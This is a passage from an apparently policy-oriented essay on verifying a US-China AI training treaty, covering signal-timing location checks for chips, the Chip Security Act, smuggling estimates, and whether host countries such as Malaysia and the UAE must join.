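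Under the same convention, a party that has a facility in a country that has not joined must take all necessary measures to get inspectors in. If it fails, it must show that it tried. An AI treaty could go further and forbid firms from doing large runs in any country that has not already agreed to inspections. That would place the burden on the firms, which can choose where to rent compute.

### Timing a chip's reply

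A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so each millisecond of delay adds at most 150 kilometres to the chip's possible distance from the server.

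Suppose the server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a signal would need at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that responds within a limit of 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland beyond it. A chip in Johor could normally respond well within the limit.

The check gives only a maximum distance. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer, so officials would repeat the test and use the fastest response. The real distance is usually well below the calculated maximum, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum and cables rarely run straight.

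Measuring a signal's travel time can show that a chip is not in China, but not which side of the Johor Strait it is on. Malaysia and Singapore are so close there that ordinary network delays would hide the difference. If Malaysia joined a treaty and Singapore did not, inspectors would still have to visit the building to confirm which country the chip was in.

Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could put the key in a small device in Johor, which would respond to location checks after the chip had been moved to Shanghai. An owner could also disconnect the chip, and officials would know only that it had stopped responding. A chip that Alibaba rents in Johor passes the checks because it is where it should be. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* accordingly assesses location checks as a way to enforce export controls against smuggling. Under a treaty on training, they would only help keep the register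 accurate.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. A House committee approved a version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that this version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including periodic audits. Operators could prepare for audits they expected. The department could also satisfy the act without using signal timing to locate any chips.

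Nvidia's trade association called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has a stake in the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing.

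By early December negotiators were considering the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Nvidia has begun to require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, Patience notes, and that software covers more than 100,000 chips. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia alone would have 36,000 chips.

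China would be unlikely to accept location checks run by the United States. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20 chip, after American politicians had called for chips to be tracked. A treaty body could instead run the servers that check locations, with both governments able to examine the chip's code. Huawei would also have to build location checks into its chips.

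### Unequal means of enforcement

An agreement that gave the United States and China identical duties would still leave them with very different powers. Washington can withhold chips from an American lab, a Chinese lab or a Malaysian company that rents out data centres. Beijing can keep founders from leaving China, review foreign investments and refuse to license technology exports, but none of this would stop an American lab from computing in the Gulf. Its closest equivalent to US control over Nvidia's chips is probably its control over rare earths. In October 2025 it announced export controls covering rare earths used to make advanced chips anywhere in the world, then suspended them within weeks. Enforcing such controls would hurt the whole chip industry, so they would be poorly suited to responding to one untested model.

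China would have good reason to distrust a supply clause, because Washington already uses chip supply to hold back Chinese AI. If BIS refused to license a Chinese cluster in Johor, Beijing could not tell whether the reason was safety or rivalry. The parties could agree that a Chinese cluster abroad would get its licence if it accepted outside testing. Washington would then give up some of its power to refuse licences in return for control over what the cluster trained.

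Amodei wants coordination with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he also opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. He can have both coordination and controls if China fears untested models enough to accept limits without getting chips in return. If it doesn't, chips are the most valuable thing Washington can offer, though they will become less valuable to China if restrictions help Huawei grow, as Nvidia argues they do.

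Smuggling would complicate the register. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is about a million H100s, if each uses as much power as a chip in Speedmatrix's Johor lease. A treaty would put these chips under Chinese inspection because they are in China, but Beijing could not declare them without admitting that its companies had evaded American law. Washington would probably have to promise not to punish anyone for a chip that China declared. Members of Congress who have spent a year on the smuggling problem would find that hard to accept.

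### Whether the hosts must join

The treaty could cover Chinese labs in Johor without Malaysia becoming a full party. Malaysia would have to let inspectors in, require data centres to keep records of their tenants, and cut off a lab when the responsible government asked. A short agreement on access could include all three commitments. Most of Malaysia's large data centre tenants come from the United States or China or depend on those countries' chips, so it would have a good reason to sign if both governments barred their firms from doing large training runs in countries that had not signed.

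An access agreement would also address Beijing's worry about American labs in the Gulf. Without one, Chinese officials would have to trust what Washington told them about a campus that the Emiratis may partly move underground. The UAE might object to foreign inspectors near its most sensitive data, but the inspectors could count chips and read power meters without seeing that data.

The UAE is a harder case than Malaysia because it has AI developers of its own. A research institute in Abu Dhabi makes the Falcon models, and G42 has helped to develop others. If the UAE signed only an access agreement for foreign labs, OpenAI would have to test a model it trained at Stargate UAE, but G42 could train one on the same campus without testing it. Washington could threaten G42's chip supply, but that threat will weaken as the campus fills with chips. A host country therefore has to be a full party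 to the agreement if it has enough chips for a frontier training run and a company that wants to do one.
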